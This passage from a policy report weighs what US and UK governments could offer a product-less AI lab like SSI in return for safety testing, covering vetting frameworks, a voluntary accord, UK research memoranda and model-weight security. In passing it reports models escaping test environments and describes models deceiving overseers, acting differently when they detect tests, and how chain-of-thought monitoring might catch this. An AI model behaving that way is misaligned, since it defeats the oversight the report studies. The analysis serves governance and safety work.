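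*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported after the 4 August meeting that the framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models, which anyone can download and run. It is unclear how much say the developers had. The order required officials to design the framework with them, but the White House called it final before the meeting took place. Some companies may have helped earlier, but it is hard to know which because neither the drafts nor the guest list is public.

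In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI policy, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, led the effort. The coalition argued that secrecy strengthens the biggest labs because everyone else has to work without knowing the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes the letter and cites a report by the news site Semafor that the White House had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its previews.

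A company that has read the framework can leave a month free before a launch, prepare the access officials will want, and think about which partners to propose. A competitor that has not read it may learn all this in the last weeks before its own launch, when a delay would do the most harm.

However, the review is voluntary and most small developers probably have no model near the threshold, so they lose little for now. The exemption may also cover many of the open-source developers that missed the preview, although they cannot check whether it does. The coalition's complaint will matter more if the review stops being voluntary in practice, for example because hospitals and banks refuse any powerful model that has not been through it. The companies that saw the rules first would then have a head start.

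The administration has given almost no public explanation for the secrecy. The best reason available is that the benchmark is classified. If the threshold were public, a developer could train a model to score just under it, and a foreign government could learn something about what the NSA can measure. That justifies hiding the tests and the threshold, but not how a developer applies, who will handle its model, or what officials may do with the results. SSI would need to know all of this before it could weigh the drawbacks of taking part.

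The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and there was no sign of a release by early December.

### Outside assessors and published criteria

Even if the framework were published, the NSA would still both set the standard and decide whether it has been met. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal by Mingyan Liu, objects that experts outside government could not catch the agency's mistakes. The "trusted partner" label also has no public criteria, so nobody can judge whether an organisation deserves it.

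Liu's first remedy is to bring in assessors from federally funded research and development centres. These are government-funded research organisations that work mostly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's scheme for approving cloud computing services. Liu accepts that another stage would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts.

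The assessors would be independent of AI companies but less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the department that would appoint them, and some of them already work with the agencies whose judgement they would be checking. They might hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark was wrong, but a cautious second opinion is still better than none.

SSI would have mixed feelings about the change. Every extra organisation that handles its model could leak its secrets. But an assessor with limits on its outside work would worry SSI less than a commercial testing company that might be working at OpenAI the following month.

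The second remedy is for NIST, with advice from the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does. There is precedent for this in older American voluntary programmes for factories with good pollution or safety records, which published their entry criteria. Without criteria, officials and developers can give early access to whichever organisations they prefer, and those left out have no rule to appeal to. Clear criteria would also help settle whether an investor like Nvidia counts as a trusted partner, and so whether a lab should show the government a model before sharing it with that investor.

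### The White House Accord

Three weeks after news of the coalition's letter, six companies got a much more direct say in the rules. On 29 September 2026, their leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that here too "super intelligence" just means AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX.

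Zuckerberg, one of the signatories, wrote the first draft. The idea grew out of a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated the text before a White House lunch on AI, and Huang helped win over the other guests, according to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reports by Semafor and Politico. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the wording. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

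The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- Internal controls should monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They should also stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently admitted that their models had got out of test environments.
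- An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator should check the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards for AI safety. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If that happened, the companies at those meetings would have helped write the first version.

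Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it had no penalties and at first no deadlines. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures. They quote Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told them that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

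Amodei called the deal only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

In December, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the six companies committed to forming internal safety teams, hiring outside auditors and announcing a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have a board committee carry out a first compliance review. The commitments remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

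The accord gives the government very little in the way of testing. None of the four layers lets a government tester see a model, and the auditors report to the board of the company that hires them. If an auditor found something serious, the accord would not oblige anyone to tell the government or the public. The companies may not have gained much by signing, either. On the same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" the growth of AI, but Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, can benefit from that promise as much as the companies that did.

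The terms would suit a no-product lab better than Executive Order 14409 does. An auditor can check whether a company monitors its models properly during training, even if it doesn't plan to release them. A lab like SSI could follow all four layers without launching anything, although an internal checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee would heavily burden such a small company.

That burden is also SSI's best reason to want a place at the regular meetings. Large companies can afford elaborate controls and may be happy to see them become standard. If the accord later becomes law, a small lab that stayed away could face rules that only a company with thousands of employees can easily follow. SSI might still skip the meetings and let others argue for lenient rules.

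No lab without products signed the accord. The lunch had 31 guests, including Musk, Bezos, Zuckerberg and Amodei (Stanciuc, 2026, *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests*). Neither Rugaber and colleagues nor Basu mentions anyone from SSI or a similar lab, so an invitation is unlikely but possible. Two SSI investors, Nvidia and Alphabet, were represented at the lunch. Both would like SSI to succeed, but they also sell chips, cloud computing and AI models, and may not want the same rules as a lab that sells nothing.

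## Investment and research partnership: the UK memoranda

Britain cannot force AI companies to accept testing either, but its government has offered them a wider range of benefits than the US government has. In 2025 it signed partnership agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, covering areas from AI tools for public services to data centres. Its testing body also does joint research with some of the companies it tests. A lab that sells no products has little use for most of the commercial terms, but joint research on AI safety is close to what SSI says it exists to do.

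### The AI Security Institute

The government set up the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By mid-2026, according to its own description, it had £66 million a year, several times the budget of the US centre, and more than 100 technical staff. SSI employs about half as many people in total. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), without saying how many years the money has to cover.

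Several of the institute's leaders used to work for the companies it tests. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, then turning to their own algorithm when it refused.

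*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Other national institutes, including the American one, use its free testing software, Inspect.

### What each side gets

The institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), signed all three memoranda. It signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) in February 2025, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) in July, and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) in December. Microsoft made a narrower agreement with the institute itself in May 2026. The table compares the four agreements.

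| Agreement | What the company may gain | What the institute may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Joint work on AI for government services; possible work on science, start-ups and the AI supply chain | Continued joint research on what models can do and their security risks |
| OpenAI | Help finding uses for its models in government and business; a possible part in AI Growth Zones, where the government speeds up the building of data centres | Possibly a new programme for sharing technical information, and joint safety research |
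| Google DeepMind | A possible "Gemini for Government" offer; a version of Gemini for schools in England; joint work on automated laboratories | Priority technical access to frontier models; information on capabilities and signs of accelerating progress; joint research |
| Microsoft | Government expertise in testing for national security risks | Joint research on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and on how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations |

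Most of the commercial terms do little more than introduce a company to a potential customer. By helping a ministry find uses for AI, the company learns what the ministry needs and may later sell it something. The promises are weak. OpenAI describes its own as "non-binding commitments to explore", and Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* found the tasks positive-sounding but vague.

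Google DeepMind made the firmest promise on testing, since its memorandum runs for 36 months and provides for "priority technical access" without a "may". The memorandum does not define priority access, which could mean an early look at a finished model or regular access to models still in training. Microsoft has given a fuller account of its reasons for taking part than the institute has. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says that only government bodies have the expertise to test for some national security risks, and that the company will use what it learns to make its products safer. The institute's notice, *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, is only a few sentences long.

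### Whether the benefits depend on testing

The three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, and none makes a commercial benefit conditional on testing access. If OpenAI stopped giving the institute access to its models, its memorandum would not require ministers to drop the company from their plans for data centres. OpenAI also could not demand a place in an AI Growth Zone in return for allowing testing.

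In practice the two may still be connected. DSIT, which wants AI companies to invest in Britain, is also the parent of the institute that tests their models, and it put both subjects into the same agreements. An executive could conclude that helping the testers might improve the company's chances of winning the next public project. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and Anthropic says the project builds on its memorandum. There is no evidence that Anthropic's cooperation on testing helped it win the work.

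One concern is that ministers are courting the firms their own officials test. Under the Google DeepMind memorandum, taking part neither helps nor harms the company in any competition for public contracts, and neither side intends to create a conflict of interest over future procurement. DSIT (2025) stated in its press release that the deal contains no financial commitments, but also highlighted more than £24 billion of private investment in British technology in a single month. The safeguards protect rival bidders for a contract, but do not cover the case of a minister who receives a bad test result about a company whose investment the government badly wants.

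OpenAI and Anthropic are also to supply a new state biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits cost the companies less than their face value, but that value is about three times the institute's yearly budget before the October increase. HM Treasury called the support a vote of confidence in Britain, and it also gives ministers a reason to stay on good terms with both companies.

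So far the AI Security Institute does not seem to have been lenient with any company. In spring 2026 it published an evaluation of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it described as one of the strongest models it had tested in that field. But publishing a high score for hacking is easier than announcing that a company's safety procedures do not work, and some companies might even see the score as praise for their model.

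### Seventeen days without new models

Events in September 2026 showed how little the memoranda could guarantee. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), drawing on reports by Politico and Bloomberg, says the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official explained that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first, and that these were American companies. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had not submitted a model.

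The US administration reversed its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access and conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged position for granted. By then Anthropic's memorandum with Britain was 19 months old and the company had worked on a government website, but these ties mattered less than Washington's request.

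SSI would face the same problem. Its main office is in California, and American officials could ask it to keep its models in the United States as easily as they asked Anthropic. Even if SSI wanted to accept a British offer, the arrangement might still need American approval. British officials would do better to get that approval before negotiating.

### Research with a lab that launches nothing

Google DeepMind has a separate research agreement with the institute. It had let the institute test its most capable models since November 2023, and in December 2025 the two added joint research, as Isaac and Larter (2025) describe in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*. The company will share proprietary models, data and ideas, and the partners plan to publish findings together. They chose three topics:

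- how to monitor a model's working notes, or chain of thought, for signs of trouble
- how models might harm people's wellbeing even while following instructions correctly
- how AI might affect the economy, which the partners will study by having models attempt realistic work tasks.

A lab with no users would have little reason to work on the wellbeing of users, but the monitoring research would suit it. If a model plans to deceive its overseers and writes the plan in its notes, a second model or a person may catch it. Monitoring fails if the notes stop reflecting what the model is doing, and a lab training ever stronger models needs to know when that happens. The institute also studies control, or how to oversee AI safely even if it does not fully share its developers' aims. SSI could use good work on either subject without releasing anything.

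The institute's staff could offer SSI experience that is hard to buy, because they have tested models from several rival companies, while researchers at SSI mostly see their own. If SSI found that its model behaved differently when a prompt looked like a test, the institute might be able to tell it whether this was common and which remedies had failed elsewhere. The institute would have to protect other companies' secrets, as SSI would want its own protected, so it could not share some of the most useful details.

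Money would be much less persuasive. The institute offers more than £15 million in grants for outside research, and its best-known scheme is the Alignment Project, which funds work on keeping advanced AI under control and faithful to what people want. Fifteen million pounds is about $20 million, roughly 0.25% of what SSI has raised. SSI might like the fund to support research on particular questions, but it can read the published results whether or not it lets testers in. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather the institute did not become a research funder at all, because that role might overstretch the technical staff who are its main strength.

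Investment could matter more to a small British lab. The government is adding £60 million to its Sovereign AI Fund, which buys stakes in British AI companies. For a start-up with no revenue and no large backer such as Nvidia, a few million pounds could be enough to persuade it to accept testing. But the state would then own part of a company it was also testing, and a bad finding would reduce the value of the state's stake. If the government makes such a deal, people other than the fund's managers should decide what the testers examine and publish.

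### Chosen topics and internal models

Through a research partnership, the state can learn a lot about one subject while learning very little about the lab. If SSI and the institute agreed to study chain-of-thought monitoring, and SSI trained a small model for the purpose, the institute could learn when monitoring works and publish a good paper on it. But it would not learn that SSI had a larger model, or whether that model was already deceiving its overseers.

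Ordinary evaluations have limits of this kind too. The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its launch in 2024 and published results on hacking, biology and software development. Their report compared o1 with earlier models but did not examine how OpenAI used it inside the company. The testers saw much more in their later work on Anthropic's safeguards, but that project was also limited to a chosen topic.

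The Google DeepMind memorandum contains a more promising model for labs like SSI. Its clause on exchanging information covers "indicators of accelerating AI progress", which could include how much of a company's research its own AI does. A lab can report this every few months even with no launch planned, and the information would help a government judge how quickly stronger models might arrive. However, the memorandum does not list the indicators or give the institute a right to check them.

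Joint research burdens a lab less than an inspection, because the lab helps to choose the topic and can keep its most sensitive work out of the project. In the participation condition, C is low, so even a modest B might be enough. For the same reason, the government should not count such a project as scrutiny, but it could ask for more as trust grows. Google DeepMind started with tests and moved on to research two years later, and SSI could do the reverse. The agreement would need to set out the later steps at the start, for example a test of the lab's strongest internal model after a year. Otherwise the research could continue for years without anyone from the state seeing that model.

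### Independent checks and a possible law

In autumn 2026, British politicians became much more interested in compulsory rules. On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single regulator able to enforce it (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The next day, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence. The government replied that this was not the right approach.

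In his October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government's plans that month included some changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents (Muncaster, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, 2026). In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified gaps in the law, including the lack of a statutory right of access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and controls on training and internal use. Controls on internal use would matter most for a no-product lab because they would apply even to models it never released.

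Burnham addressed part of this on 30 November, when he appeared before senior MPs with a letter from the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They had warned him that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes their judgement that current safety methods have "significant limitations". Burnham published the letter the same day, which suggests the institute is free to give ministers unwelcome news. But the letter covered the whole industry, so it did not put any one company's investment in Britain at risk.

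Andy Burnham proposed four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent verification, and AI that does good rather than harm. On verification, he suggested independent experts might be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee behind the November report, asked whether the companies would accept this, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Burnham answered that he had been talking to the leading labs, including Anthropic, and that some people at those labs thought governments needed to intervene.

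Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham offered its experts to companies that want independent evaluation. He promised to pass a cyber security bill, but his announcement did not include a bill giving the institute a right to see models. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend and planned to speak to the head of OpenAI.

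A British law would put much less pressure on SSI than on those three companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Anthropic and OpenAI sell to British customers, so Parliament has obvious ways to make them comply. SSI has offices in California and Israel and sells nothing in Britain. In the participation condition, p is therefore close to zero under British law, however strict the law becomes. A strict law might even discourage SSI from opening a London office to work with the institute, since the office would give British regulators power over the company. The compact could increase the pressure on SSI if the United States signed it and then required independent checks at home.

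## Government help to protect model weights from foreign spies

Protection from foreign spies may be the offer a lab with no products values most. If a rival stole a model from OpenAI or Google, the company would still have its customers and its other products. SSI would have little left, because almost all of its value lies in its models and unpublished research.

SSI also has fewer people to protect its model weights than a company with billions in sales, which can pay for a large security team. SSI has about 50 employees and presumably wants most of them to do research. It can afford guards and security consultants, but it cannot buy everything a spy agency knows about how other spy agencies work. A government could offer some of that knowledge.

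### Five levels of security

The usual scale for how well a lab protects its weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the non-profit research organisation RAND. The report draws on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing employees and armed break-ins, and finds that attackers have already used the vast majority of them. It uses estimates of which attackers could manage each method to define five levels of security.

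| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, encrypted weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews, qualified staff always available |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Fewer people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
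| SL4 | Routine operations by leading spy agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers of defence |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, because a thief needs only one way in. A well-guarded server does not keep the weights safe if a researcher has left a copy on a laptop.

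Even SL2 would strain a small lab. If "always available" means one security specialist on duty around the clock, the lab needs about five, which would be a tenth of SSI's staff. SL4 would raise awkward questions about SSI's investors, since Nvidia has already had access to its research.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

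SSI largely avoids one obstacle to SL5, which is letting customers reach a model over the internet at any time. RAND called for new research on how to do this at SL5. A lab that uses its models only internally can put them on a separate network, which would inconvenience only its own staff. However, SSI probably keeps its weights in data centres that belong to Google or other suppliers, so it would need their cooperation.

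### Preparing for the most capable attackers

Since 2025 a non-profit group, the SL5 Task Force, has been working out what the top level, SL5, would involve. It wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding they need it. The group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips.

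A lab would need SL5 mainly when its AI was close to doing AI research without human help. Thiergart and colleagues argue that a model at that point is worth more for the research it does inside the company than for what customers would pay to use it. SSI sells no products, so any value its models have already comes from their use in its own research.

Under the draft, a lab would keep its weights in "weight enclaves", groups of machines that run only approved code. Each enclave would be in a single building, and a physical limit on its connection would restrict how fast data could leave. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the connection carries one megabyte a second. A thief who had broken through every other defence would still need 23 days to copy the weights, and the lab might notice in that time.

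Thiergart and colleagues are less sure about employees with access. Their draft sorts them into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. They call this the strongest imitation of government clearances a private company could manage, but do not know whether it would be enough. Labs might need classified contracts or a new law before the government could help.

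Officials and researchers are now turning the scale into formal standards. The agenda for NIST's July workshop (2026) included talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, and the US testing centre's own framework for data-centre security. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's original study, proposes a national effort to reach the top level.

Part of this is possible now. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a data center that engineers could build with proven technology to run finished models. It would have fixed software and few outside connections, so SSI might run a model there but could hardly develop the next one.

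It is harder to find out what labs have achieved so far. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, one of the task force's leaders noted that labs did not make their levels public, and said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held model weights, which would fall short of SL2. The speaker expected this to become rarer, and labs may have stopped it by now.

### Ideas that fit in a conversation

SSI's research ideas may be worth as much as its weights, and they are harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines how labs could protect techniques that make AI better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, improved techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole techniques that cut the computing power needed to an eighth would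 save about two years.

An employee can give away an idea like this in a short conversation or a few lines of code. Old messages may also contain it. In 2023, a breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system exposed details of the company's designs, according to *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief.

As their main remedy, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest dividing up the knowledge so that few people know all of it. That would be difficult at a lab of 50 people, many of whom presumably work on the same few ideas, though a small staff is quicker to vet. At the two highest levels of protection, researchers would also have to accept limits on travel and communication, and the lab might need government support.

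### Stolen weights and copied answers

China has several ways of getting American technology. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that the Chinese Communist Party seems to use many tools, including hacking, buying data and intercepting it in transit. Employees can also leak secrets. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

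The American government's most detailed public complaint about Chinese AI companies concerns distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, rather than the theft of weights. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA published an advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models, according to WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026), a notice to water utilities. The campaigns had gone on since late 2024, and the agencies described which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy.

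A company can distil a model without access to its weights, by sending it a huge number of questions and training an imitation on the answers. The developer can respond by finding and closing suspicious accounts. A thief who has the weights has the original model and can run it on private computers, where the developer cannot monitor its use or cut off access. The thief can also train away the model's safeguards.

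SSI has no public model to query, so it does not need help against distillation. It faces the risk that someone will steal its weights, but the advisory should not count as evidence that Chinese companies have stolen any lab's weights.

### What the agencies offer

The main American offer is in NSPM-11, a national security memorandum from June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises new partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure advanced AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a law firm's summary, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to develop these partnerships. The offer covers several things that a lab could not fully supply for itself:

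- **Warnings.** An agency that spies on foreign hackers may learn that they are planning to attack a lab before the lab sees any sign of it.
- **Staff vetting.** An employer can check references and criminal records, but only a government can compare a job applicant with its intelligence files.
- **Security testing.** Agency staff can attack a lab's defences in a joint exercise, using their knowledge of how hostile states operate.
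- **Secure buildings and joint research.** The government has long experience of building rooms and networks for secrets, and can help to develop defences that no company would pay for alone.

The NSA's AI Security Center is responsible for much of this work, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, which places technical experts in government. The centre is also supposed to help companies resist distillation. The only condition Horizon mentions is that a company be willing, so SSI could apparently take part without a product. But the memorandum does not oblige the NSA to accept every company that asks, and a small lab may have to wait behind the suppliers of models the armed forces already use.

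CISA publishes security guidance and runs a partnership with leading AI companies on cyber defence. By June 2026 it was on its third acting director and had lost about a third of its staff in a year, so it may struggle to give a new company much attention. The FBI helps mainly after a break-in, by investigating it.

In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the spy agency GCHQ, advises companies on defending against hackers. The National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, advises them on spies and physical security. Together they publish Secure Innovation, a set of guidance for technology start-ups. Anyone can read the guidance, so it gives SSI no reason to accept testing.

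Help with vetting is probably the most valuable offer for SSI. A lab can pay former NSA staff to test its defences, but they no longer have access to the agency's files. Vetting would be harder for SSI's Tel Aviv office, because American officials may know less about people who have spent their careers abroad, and the Israeli government might want to be involved.

### The NSA's other roles

A lab that asks the NSA for protection is turning to an agency that can also cause it problems. The NSA's director decides which models are covered under Executive Order 14409, and the agency's AI Security Center works with the US testing centre on evaluations. Staff who come to inspect the lab's security might report what they learn about its models.

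VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the US testing centre about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they might with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this research, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. According to VandeHei, the NSA has also privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models.

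The officials had a serious reason for the request, since broken encryption would expose banks and governments everywhere. Founders who are sincere about safety might even be grateful for the request. But SSI has only one project, so a pause that stops part of Google's research could stop most of SSI's. To get the NSA's help guarding a discovery, SSI would also have to tell the agency something about it, and could not be sure that the agency would only guard it.

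The government could reduce this worry with a written rule that security staff may not pass on what they learn about a lab's models, except in an emergency. Officials would then have to learn about the models through testing, on terms the lab had agreed to. This would also improve scrutiny, because someone whose job is to test a model can assess it much better than a security inspector who happens to hear about it.

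### Testing without copying the weights

Testing creates its own security risk. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes exploiting extra copies in less secure places, outside firms that hold a lab's information, and people with approved access. A careless testing arrangement could involve all three. In the earlier invented example, each percentage point of theft risk cost the lab $50 million a year, so testing that raised the risk by a fifth of a point would cost it $10 million a year.

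Sending the weights to a government building would be the riskiest arrangement. RAND notes that even organisations that invested heavily in security, including several American intelligence agencies, have suffered severe breaches. A testing body that held copies of several labs' models would also be an attractive target, because a spy could steal them all from one place.

Testers can avoid most of this danger by going to the lab and working on its computers. OpenAI's trial with embedded assessors already puts outsiders inside the company. RAND's SL3 measures would let testers question a model through software that keeps them from copying the weights. That access is enough for many tests of what a model can do, whether it deceives people, and how it behaves without safeguards.

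Testers who study a model's inner workings need more access, because they have to run code close to the weights. Under the SL5 draft, this would happen inside a weight enclave, where the lab must test and digitally sign all code before it runs. That would slow down a tester who rewrites an experiment ten times a day. The lab could approve common tools in advance, but testers would still have to wait to try anything new.

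The testers' records need protection too. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's answers among the things a lab must guard, because a rival could use them for distillation. A lab with no products therefore first faces a small risk of distillation when it lets testers in. Test records are probably much smaller than the collections of answers the Chinese companies gathered, but they may come from a far stronger model. The testers could leave the full records at the lab and take away only their findings.

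Somebody then has to decide which findings may be released. If the lab's security team decides, it can withhold an embarrassing result by calling it a secret. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research partly addresses this by letting OpenAI redact confidential details but not findings that are merely unfavourable. If the testers work for a government, an official who has no part in promoting the lab could settle disputes.

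Testing models on the lab's computers also makes it easier for the lab to cheat, for example by showing testers a weaker model than the one its researchers use. Testers could record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and return later to check that the same model was in use. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful to a thief, but it would not uncover a second model the lab had never mentioned, so testers would also need to see records of how the lab uses its computers.

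The number of testers also matters. Some of RAND's experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to a lab's weights. If 20 people at SSI had access, a team of six testers would raise the number by 30%. Officials could keep the team small and have the agency that vets the lab's staff vet the testers too.

If SSI accepts government help with security, agreeing to safety testing becomes a smaller step. The lab will already have let officials into its buildings and shown them how its systems fit together, so admitting a few testers adds less risk. This is a good reason to negotiate security help and testing together, even if different people do the work.

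### Should protection depend on testing?

Many people would object to making protection part of a bargain. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want the government to treat the security of frontier labs as a national responsibility instead of a private business decision. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants the government to protect the whole AI sector as critical infrastructure, the status that power grids and banks have. It argues that weaknesses extend across companies, so no company can deal with them alone.

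The case for protecting every lab, including those that refuse safety testing, is strong because a theft would also harm people who had no say in the lab's decisions. If a hostile government stole a model and used it to attack hospitals, the hospitals would suffer whether or not the lab had cooperated with testers.

A threat to withhold protection would also be hard to carry out. Suppose SSI told officials that it had an extremely dangerous model and then refused to let them test it. No sensible official would leave the model unguarded to punish the refusal. If SSI expects help in any emergency, it has less reason to give up anything for it beforehand. In the participation condition, B includes only what a lab would lose by refusing, so protection may be much less valuable as an inducement than it is to the lab.

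The government does not have enough skilled people to protect every lab equally. There are many neolabs, and providing vetting, security tests and secure buildings for each would be expensive. Taxpayers might also ask why they should protect a $32 billion company's trade secrets for free. Free protection could even lead labs to spend less on their own security.

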